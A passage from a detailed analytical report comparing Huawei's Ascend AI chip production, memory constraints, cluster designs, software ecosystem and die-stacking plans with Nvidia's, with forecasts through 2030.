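| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All Ascends | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

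Huawei's chip output nearly doubles from the 800,000 or so it made in 2025, but its compute output probably rises by only about half, because the newer 950 has smaller logic dies than the 910C and so counts for less compute. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 2025 chips to be 910Cs and about 150,000 to be 910Bs, which have half as much logic silicon. Together, the 2025 chips come to roughly 0.58 million H100-equivalents.

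Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip. The gap between the companies has two parts:

- Number of chips: 5.9 million / 1.5 million ≈ 3.9
- Compute per chip: 3.9 / 0.59 ≈ 6.6
- Total compute: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei produces only 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

The true figure is more likely to be below 4 percent than above it. H100-equivalents measure rated speed, and according to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C does about 60 percent of the work of an H100, not the 80 percent its rating implies. The 950DT is also late. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in the autumn that systems built on it were still in testing and would ship in volume at the end of 2026 or the start of 2027, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*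 (2026). This fits Downing's finding that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 0.72 million H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of Nvidia's.

### What Chinese HBM could support

Huawei cannot rely on foreign HBM for long, since its stockpile is running out and governments may stop the smuggling. Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM and without counting the 950PR. If HBM sets the limit, a company's compute output is the amount of usable HBM it can get multiplied by the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Nvidia can get more usable HBM than Huawei and pairs more compute with each gigabyte.

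| Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total compute** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

In 2026 most of the gap comes from the supply of memory. By 2028 Chinese manufacturers should have many more wafers in HBM production and better yields, which cuts Nvidia's advantage in memory by a factor of more than six. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples over the same two years. If that advantage stayed at 2.7 times, the total gap in 2028 would be about 30 times instead of 100.

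Nvidia can keep adding logic to each chip in ways that Huawei cannot match. TSMC gives Nvidia denser transistors and plans packages with room for far more silicon by 2028. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and will be 17.5 times as fast in 2027. Huawei told customers in September 2025 that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". Memory still limits how many chips Huawei can finish in 2028, but the bottleneck moves to chip performance in the sense that each extra gigabyte of memory adds only a ninth as much compute at Huawei as it would at Nvidia.

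The factor of 9 is uncertain because it depends heavily on one unreleased product, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Early reports gave that chip a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes because Nvidia is considering cheaper versions during the memory shortage. Part of Nvidia's advantage in 2028 would therefore come from using less memory per chip, which Huawei could do too. Huawei would then need more logic silicon for each chip, and SMIC's wafer supply might limit production.

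Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. A 950DT has about as much bandwidth as an H100, and slightly more per gigabyte of memory than the chips Nvidia is selling in 2026. The gap in total bandwidth is therefore smaller, at 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. This is the fairer comparison for much of inference, which is often limited by how fast chips can read data from memory. Both figures are still much larger than the 26-fold gap in compute from all sources in 2026, because they count only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM.

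In its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers reach their planned wafer rates only at the end of each year, and that a chip is finished five months after work starts on its memory. Together these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They look reasonable given how late Chinese HBM has been, but a few months of progress or delay could change the result for a single year.

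On these estimates, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's grows about fourfold, to nearly 100 million. Huawei's output therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 percent of Nvidia's. The scale theory predicts a rising share, but at this level the increase makes little difference to the balance of compute.

Huawei has since moved up the launch of its next chip, the 960. The training version, the 960DT, will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters early, as Peddie (2026) points out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, though Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. According to Huawei's roadmap, the 960 will perform twice as well as the 950. If each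 960 also needs twice as much memory, the same supply of HBM will be enough for only half as many chips, and total compute will not increase.

Smuggling memory would help Huawei more than an earlier launch would. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Epoch AI calls this volume implausible, but it would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and several times that at the price a Shenzhen broker quoted in November.

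The scale theory's best case is for 2030. If Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, that would be 18 times the HBM wafers expected at the end of 2026. If Huawei also keeps doubling the speed of its chips with each generation, it would make about 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, according to Epoch AI's rough calculation. Nvidia's estimated output for 2028 is still about 7 times as much, and will probably grow by 2030. Even so, Huawei would be producing 14 to 20 times as much as in 2026, which would matter a lot to Chinese developers.

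### If memory were plentiful

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die, compared with the 250,000 to 300,000 that Chinese HBM would support. They also estimated that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, and tens of millions a year if it made nothing else.

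Five million 910Cs would be worth about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei would nearly match Nvidia in number of chips, but each Huawei chip would have about a fifth of the compute of an Nvidia chip. Plentiful memory would therefore shrink the gap from 26 times to about 6 times.

Even that may be optimistic, because it depends on SMIC's yields. At the yields in the earlier table of die sizes, one wafer provides enough good dies for seven 910Cs. Five million 910Cs would need about 714,000 wafers, nearly all of the 720,000 that SMIC could process in a year at its forecast rate for 2026. Ascend 950s have smaller dies, so 5 million would need only about 200,000 wafers. But they would provide only as much compute as 2.5 million H100s, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

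Analysts also disagree about how much advanced capacity SMIC has. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach half a million by 2030. The fivefold increase implies that SMIC started from about 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025. The article also cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend takes eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a production line that SMIC opens in the summer of 2026 would add no finished Ascends until 2027.

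Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has said that China's advanced factories can't meet demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). This gives some support to Chan's view that logic dies are the main bottleneck, but it doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues, who argue that SMIC could make enough AI dies if it prioritized them. But Huawei also sells phones, so using more wafers for Ascends would leave fewer for phone chips, a tradeoff that total capacity figures don't show.

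### McGuire's forecast a year later

When McGuire made his forecast in December 2025, public estimates of Huawei's output were low. The US Commerce Department had put China's production for the year at 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans had said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire took 400,000 as his median case. He doubled every figure for an aggressive case, which he thought Huawei was unlikely to exceed by much.

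| | McGuire's median case | McGuire's aggressive case | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | about 2% | about 4% | just under 4% |

The aggressive case was right for 2025. Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 Huawei cards, and the market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped in China that year. For 2026, Huawei is halfway between the two cases, and Nvidia is making fewer chips than McGuire expected.

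His conclusion holds despite the error because the gap was so large. Doubling the estimate of Huawei's chips raises its 2025 output from 2.5 to 5 percent of Nvidia's. Comparing that 5 percent with Epoch AI's figure for 2026 suggests that Huawei has been falling further behind, as the dependence theory predicts, although the two methods of scoring chips differ slightly. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei's output falls to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027.

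However, Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was the second to underestimate how many chips Huawei could make. They left out chips like the 950PR because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Both forecasts were close about the parts they counted, but Huawei found ways around the shortage, first with its stockpile and then with a new design. The estimates for 2028 could also be too low.

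### Other Chinese makers

All these estimates use Huawei to represent China, but Huawei makes only about half of China's chips. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million cards in total in 2025, according to IDC. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 each, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and others made the remaining non-Huawei cards.

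Cambricon gets the most attention from investors. Fortune (2025) reported a 4,300 percent surge in its revenue, from a very small base. But its chips are weaker than Huawei's. According to McGuire, its best chip, the Siyuan 590, has 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and McGuire calculated that this many Siyuan 590s would have 12 percent of the compute of 800,000 Ascends. On the same basis, the 116,000 cards Cambricon shipped in 2025 have about 5 percent of the compute of those Ascends.

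If these companies are added to the Chinese total, Nvidia's rivals should be added to the American one. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips had 34 percent as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025. If every Chinese card from companies other than Huawei were as good as an Ascend, which is a generous assumption, China's total would be twice Huawei's. China's 2026 output would then be about 6 percent of Nvidia's and Google's combined. If only Cambricon were added to Huawei, it would be about 3 percent. Including AMD and Amazon would lower both figures a little.

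The smaller makers use the same Chinese HBM as Huawei, so while memory is scarce, higher output at Cambricon partly reduces Huawei's output.

### Why Chinese suppliers lead at home

About 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, according to the IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia had 55 percent of the market, Chinese makers 41 percent and AMD 4 percent. If Nvidia had sold nothing and the other companies' sales had stayed the same, the Chinese share would have been 91 percent without Chinese factories making any more cards.

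The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI accelerator market would fall to 8 percent in 2026, from 66 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Bernstein and IDC differ on 2025, perhaps because they define the market differently. Nvidia's H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, 虎嗅网 reports. Xu told reporters that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China, based on the sales Huawei could count.

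Research firms disagree about how far China's AI server market has shifted to Chinese chips. In June, TrendForce forecast that foreign companies' share would fall from 34 percent to 21 percent in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would have 23 percent, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. By August, TrendForce was predicting a Chinese share of 90 percent.

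Total supply better shows whether Chinese chips have replaced the missing foreign ones. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If that growth rate held for all Chinese cards, China would get about 3 million domestic cards that year, a million fewer than it got from all suppliers in 2025.

Chinese makers compare better with Nvidia on compute. The H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China for most of 2025, has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. Even if all of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were H20s, they were worth less than 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Huawei alone made more than that in 2025, and it adds about 0.3 million in 2026. Together with the smaller makers' output, that roughly replaces the compute China lost with the H20, though not all of the memory bandwidth. So Chinese chips have substituted for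 the weakened American chips that China was allowed to buy, which is much easier than matching what American companies buy at home.

Huawei also earns far less from AI chips than Nvidia does from its data-centre business. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter, and at that rate it earns as much in about twelve days as Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026.

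### Will supply meet demand by 2028 or 2030?

Bernstein makes the boldest forecast, that Chinese supply will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026). It also reports that Bernstein expects the domestic share to rise from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2027. The article warrants some caution because Forkast, the news site that published it, produces its articles with AI, and this one gives Nvidia's 2024 share as 39 percent instead of 66.

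Huawei is less optimistic. 界面新闻 reports that Xu expects supply and demand for AI hardware to balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps later in China. He said that Ascend production fell far short of domestic needs, so Huawei had no plans for a general expansion abroad. A chip seller has some reason to advertise strong demand, but little reason to tell customers that they may have to wait three years.

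Prices also point to a shortage in 2026. The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by the autumn, according to 虎嗅网. The chip does not use HBM, so other parts are scarce as well. Ordinary memory is expensive, and SMIC may not be making enough dies.

By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028. That is barely more than its total from all sources in 2026, which Xu calls far too little. For Bernstein to be right, Huawei would have to make many more chips without HBM, smuggle a lot of memory or get Chinese HBM much sooner than Epoch AI expects. Demand could also turn out lower, for instance if Chinese developers rented more of their compute abroad, but the American rule of November 2026 makes that less likely.

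The forecasts for 2030 are easier to believe, partly because they assume a fairly small market. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply $21 billion worth of chips in 2026 and about 86 percent of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Their sales would grow by about 29 percent a year, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 117 percent in the year to July 2026. Under these forecasts, China could become nearly self-sufficient in chips and still fall further behind in compute.

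Forecasts in dollars are also a poor guide to how much compute the money will buy. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumed, the 950DT would provide about 30 percent as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the price of about $37,000 that Reuters reported in September, it provides only about 16 percent as much.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output roughly doubles every year from 2026. Supply could catch up with Chinese demand if demand grew more slowly, which is possible if most buyers want to run modest models in factories and offices. Supply is much less likely to catch up if Chinese developers try to match the largest American training runs, since the compute used for those has grown about fourfold a year.

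## Can many weaker chips replace fewer strong ones?

Many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones for much AI work, but less efficiently. In Huawei's own tests, a system of 384 Ascend chips ran a large model about as fast, chip for chip, as an older Nvidia system, and Huawei has trained one of its own large models on 6,000 Ascends. But weaker chips must exchange more data and use more electricity to do the same work, and Huawei's software still leaves some of their capacity unused. Chinese developers have to make up for those losses with more chips, which they can't easily get.

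### How chips share the work

The largest models need many chips, however good each one is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte each they would fill 800 gigabytes, and an Ascend 950DT holds at most 144. Developers therefore divide a model among chips, which calculate for a moment, exchange results, wait for the slowest and start again. Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, describes a standard way to estimate how long each round takes:

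time = slowest chip's calculation + data exchanged / network speed + synchronisation

Adding chips shortens only the time spent calculating. Suppose a round takes 100 strong chips 12 milliseconds, 10 to calculate and 2 to share results. With 600 chips that are each a sixth as fast, calculating still takes 10 milliseconds, but more chips have to share results. If sharing takes 4 milliseconds, the round takes 14, and getting back to 12 requires 750 chips. If sharing takes 12 milliseconds, no number of chips is enough.

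How often chips must exchange data depends on what the developer divides among them. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of one) to only a few. Liao, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, compares the main ways of dividing the work.

| What the developer divides | When chips exchange data | How far apart the chips can be |
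|---|---|---|
| A single calculation | Many times in every layer of the model | Very close together |
| The experts | In bursts, among all the chips that hold experts | Within one fast network |
| The layers | When one group of chips passes results to the next | In different racks |
| The training data | Once per training step | In different halls |

*UBEP* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems, notes that the last two methods work on the networks of ordinary clusters. The first two need faster networks, which is where Nvidia's and Huawei's designs differ.

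### From 72 chips to 8,192

Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack with copper. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Each chip can send only 100 gigabytes a second out of the rack, so developers try to keep the heaviest communication within the rack.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks and switches in four more. Its network is non-blocking, and most of the links between racks are optical. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chip's bandwidth falls by less than 3 percent when it communicates outside its group of eight. The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. The link speeds in the table come from Epoch AI, and the compute figures count a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

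| | Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 180 | 310 | 4,100 |
| Link speed per chip | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Can all chips use their full link speed at once? | Yes | Yes | No |

CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the compute of the Nvidia rack and about twice the memory bandwidth. *StrataCL* (2026) reports that each 910C contains two dies, each of which reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second. Huang's claim that links between chips can make up for slower memory therefore holds for this pair of systems. But a 910C and a Blackwell chip each take eight stacks of HBM, so CloudMatrix uses 3,072 stacks while Nvidia's rack uses 576. CloudMatrix's stacks are older and cheaper, but HBM is the component China finds hardest to make, and joining more chips uses more of it.

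CloudMatrix stops at 384 chips because each of its main switches has 48 ports, one for each group of eight chips. To add a 49th group, Huawei would need larger switches or another layer of them. Another layer would make some messages take longer and require more optical links, which cost money, draw power and break down.

For the SuperPoD, Huawei settled for a hierarchical network instead. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while traffic between distant ones passes through shared links that can become congested. The 1 terabyte a second in the table is how much data a chip can send into the network, but a distant chip may receive much less. Epoch AI points out that Huawei doesn't publish how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which would settle the matter.

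An uneven network makes the choice of workload matter more, but it doesn't rule out serious training. Google links up to 9,216 of its own chips in a network where speed also depends on position, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that arguably two of the three best models were trained on Google's chips. A SuperPoD has about as much compute as 23 Nvidia racks, and its advantage over them is that its network may be much faster than the 100 gigabytes a second between racks.

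Sparse models are the best fit for clusters of many weaker chips. Spreading a model's experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run, which makes up for some of its weakness. The messages between chips are frequent but small, so they depend more on how quickly a chip can send and receive than on the bandwidth of the links. These clusters are poorly suited to work in which every chip constantly needs large amounts of data from every other chip, because most of that traffic crosses the slow upper layers of the network. Liao advises keeping such work inside a single SuperPoD, where distances are shorter.

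### What Huawei announced in September 2026

At its annual conference in Shanghai, Huawei presented the Atlas 960E. The system joins 4,096 of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 960 chips and performs 8 billion billion 8-bit operations a second, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a reprint of Huawei's press release. That is about one H100-equivalent per chip. Because the Ascend 960 is stronger than the Ascend 950, the 960E needs only half as many chips to match the total compute of the full 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192.

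The 960E's main novelty is near-package optics, which turn electrical signals into light a few centimetres from the chip. Huawei says 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and double the time the system runs without a fault. The number of parts matters because even if each module lasted 100 years on average, 48,000 of them would produce more than one failure a day.

A larger version with 15,488 chips should follow in late 2027. It will fill 220 racks and about 2,200 square metres, according to Jin's *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (2026).

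Huawei has delivered much less than it has announced. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C are in place. If all were full CloudMatrix 384s, they would hold more than 384,000 chips, a large share of the 910Cs Huawei has made. Systems with the Ascend 950 have also entered commercial use, according to TechNode, but Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gives their maximum size as 1,024 chips, not the announced 8,192. Customers may so far be getting single pods, which would avoid the most congested layer of the network.

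Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), which reprints Huawei's account of a press briefing. At the briefing, Liao said that the cluster is for training, and that six or seven Chinese laboratories will aim for models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. If each chip equals half an H100, the cluster would equal about 128,000 H100s, enough to train a leading model if the network and software work well enough. It would also need most of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

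### Does cheap electricity help?

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts and a Blackwell NVL72 about 145. Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same rated compute, at 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent compared with 0.8 for Nvidia's. The difference will probably grow. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Huawei's new optics save 550 kilowatts across 4,096 chips, or about 130 watts per chip, which is less than a tenth of the CloudMatrix 384's total power draw per chip.

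The extra electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Matching one Nvidia rack with Huawei's hardware takes about 190 extra kilowatts, which costs around $130,000 a year at an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The rack's 72 Nvidia B300s cost about $2.9 million at the price Epoch AI assumes. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that China has also offered companies that buy domestic chips subsidies of up to half their energy cost. At the maximum rate, the subsidy would almost cancel a 2.3-fold disadvantage in efficiency.

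China is also unlikely to run out of power for its own chips. It generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.6 gigawatts. Running them constantly for a year would use 14 terawatt-hours, just over 0.1 percent of China's supply. If Huawei somehow made as much compute as Nvidia will in 2026, running it would take about 42 gigawatts, or under 4 percent of China's electricity.

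So Huang is right that China has enough electricity to run inefficient chips. But the same numbers show that this helps little in 2026, because China would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. A data centre with power to spare can keep old chips running for longer, or use a network with more switches and optical links, but these gains are modest. Abundant power would be a bigger advantage if Chinese factories made ten or twenty times as many chips while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

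Even in China, power can limit a single site. Liao told journalists that about 200,000 chips was a fairly conservative number for one campus, given its power supply. At CloudMatrix's power use per chip, 200,000 chips would draw almost 300 megawatts.

### CANN and CUDA

Programmers usually use a framework such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for an AI chip directly. The chipmaker's software then translates their program into operations the chip can perform, decides where to keep the data and manages communication with other chips. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which it first released in 2018.

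Efficient software can greatly reduce the number of chips a company needs. Epoch AI cites a test by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. A company using the slower program could need nearly five times as many chips to serve the same users.

Huang gave Patel two reasons why developers stay with CUDA. It runs on several hundred million chips, so software written for it has users everywhere. It is also thoroughly tested, so when a program fails, developers can usually assume the mistake is in their own code. Patel objected that Nvidia's largest customers already write their own kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest calculations. If so, CUDA does less to keep large developers with Nvidia than it does to keep small ones. The leading Chinese laboratories also have engineers who can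 write kernels, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to do so.

Several changes make the switch easier. Unlike earlier Ascends, the Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of parallel programming, and Huawei has published the source code of many parts of CANN. Liao writes that DeepSeek has adopted TileLang, a programming language from Peking University, as a main way of writing kernels. TileLang code is less tied to one company's chips than CUDA code is.

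Demanding customers could then help improve CANN by using it, as they did with CUDA. When a laboratory trains a new model, it finds slow or faulty parts. Huawei can fix these and learn what to improve in its next chip, which makes training easier for the next laboratory. Chinese laboratories publish many of their designs, which should speed this up. But Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA and finds that Chinese laboratories prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. That favours the dependence theory on the test of what developers choose, although some of the preference may be due to lock-in.

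### Running models on Ascend

Running a model on many weaker chips is easier than training one on them. A company can run many separate copies, and a fault in one affects only the users it is serving. In training, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks, and a single failure can hold up all of them.

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, measured how fast CloudMatrix runs DeepSeek-R1, a sparse model. They spread its experts over 320 dies, one per die. The table compares their results with DeepSeek's figures for its own service on Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

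| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's prompt | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing the answer | 1,943 | 1,850 |

An Ascend chip did much better than an H800 on the first task and slightly better on the second, despite a lower rated speed. The comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's advantage, because its figures come from controlled tests, while DeepSeek's are averages from a live service with uneven demand. The H800 also dates from 2023. Still, the result is good evidence that a large network and carefully written software can make up for a weaker chip on a suitable model.

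Giving each user fast responses is harder. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second when each user had to receive a new token within 50 milliseconds. When Zuo and colleagues cut that limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip produced only 538, because it could serve fewer users at once. All chips face this trade-off, but it is a bigger problem when chips are scarce.

DeepSeek's V4 models support Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, and their design suits hardware with limited memory. As a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far and rereads it for every new token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model keeps a tenth as much of this data as its predecessor and does about a quarter of the calculation per token. DeepSeek also stores the models' expert weights as 4-bit numbers, a format that the Ascend 950 can handle directly and the 910C can't. None of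 this is evidence that V4 was trained on Ascends, since a developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's.

### Training models on Ascend

Huawei has had the clearest success. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the company trained a model of that name on 6,000 Ascend chips and that it performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1. The model has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion for each token. The chips did useful calculation at 30 percent of their rated speed, up from 18.9 percent in an earlier set-up with 4,000 chips. Each chip therefore processed about 60 percent more text, which is as useful as having 60 percent more chips.

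The system processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, training a model like DeepSeek's larger V4, on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion parameters active per token, would take about eleven months. With 60,000 chips it would take five weeks, if the larger system were equally efficient. China has enough Ascend chips for a run of that size, but someone would have to gather a large number of them in one place and get them to work together.

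DeepSeek had much more trouble. Epoch AI reports that it tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Zuo and colleagues' claim that CANN makes moving existing programs "almost friction-free".

Huawei's engineers, however, had simulated many possible designs for Pangu and picked one that would run efficiently on Ascends, whereas DeepSeek started with its own design and methods. Pangu shows that Ascends can train a large model when the chipmaker also designs it, but an outside laboratory could not rely on them to do so, as R2 shows.

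Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has also reportedly trained models on Ascends. That alone is weaker evidence than Huawei's figures for Pangu, because it doesn't show whether the training took far more chips or time than it would have on Nvidia's chips. Analysts say training in China still often relies on American chips, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

The Ascend 950DT should provide a better test in 2027. Xu said in September that training tests on it had gone well and that many Chinese developers would use it from the following year (LiveNews.co.nz). Huawei planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud service, in China from 30 September and worldwide from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). If an outside laboratory trained a leading model on these chips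 and published the number of chips and the training time, that would be stronger evidence than anything Huawei has reported so far.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's other answer to weak chips is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to put more transistors in each chip. SMIC would still make each layer with the older machines it has, but two layers fit nearly twice as many transistors into the same area.

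Stacking also shortens some connections, because a signal can cross from one layer to the next instead of travelling along the surface of a large die. Huawei also hopes to stack memory on top of logic later. At present, data enters and leaves a logic die at its edges. Doubling a die's length and width gives it four times the area for calculation but only twice the edge. Memory stacked above the die could connect across its whole surface.

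The first product is a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 7 September 2026. Huawei claims that the chip has 55 percent more transistors per square millimetre at the same process node, and that power use is 66 percent lower for the part that runs AI, 58 percent lower for graphics and 41 percent lower for the fastest general-purpose cores (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

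The 41 percent needs some explanation. Epoch AI found that Huawei measured it by running the new chip at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts. The power a chip uses in switching is roughly proportional to voltage squared times frequency:

(0.9 / 1.1)² × (2.5 / 2.75) ≈ 0.61

The lower voltage and frequency alone would therefore cut power by about 39 percent. Stacking seems to let the chip do the same work at these lower settings. Huawei also reports a 13 percent higher top speed, but at full voltage, so a user can't get both gains in full at the same time.

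Huawei's phone comparison is even weaker evidence about stacking. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) reports that the first phone with the chip is 42 percent faster overall than its predecessor. But the predecessor had a Kirin 9020, and Huawei has since made a faster unstacked chip, the 9030 Pro.

A teardown suggests that the first version is also less ambitious than the plan. Huawei's paper on the technique says designers can split a circuit between layers almost cell by cell, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. But the 9050 Pro's lower die mostly holds cache (a small store of fast memory) and circuits for moving data in and out, according to Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin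 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the design to a method AMD already uses to add cache to its processors. Cache runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better, so it is a sensible place to start. In the Mate 90 series, the Pro Max has the stacked chip, while the ordinary Mate 90 and the Pro have other Kirin chips, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. Limited supply could be a reason, though phone makers often save their best chip for the most expensive model.

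Huawei does not plan to stack logic in an AI chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Size is one reason for the wait. If a factory bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up, it can't choose which dies to pair, and a stack works only if both of its dies do. At the defect rate assumed earlier for SMIC, the yields before any bonding failures would be:

| Die | One die works | Both dies in a stack work |
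|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 logic die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Largest practical die, 800 mm² | 12% | 1.4% |

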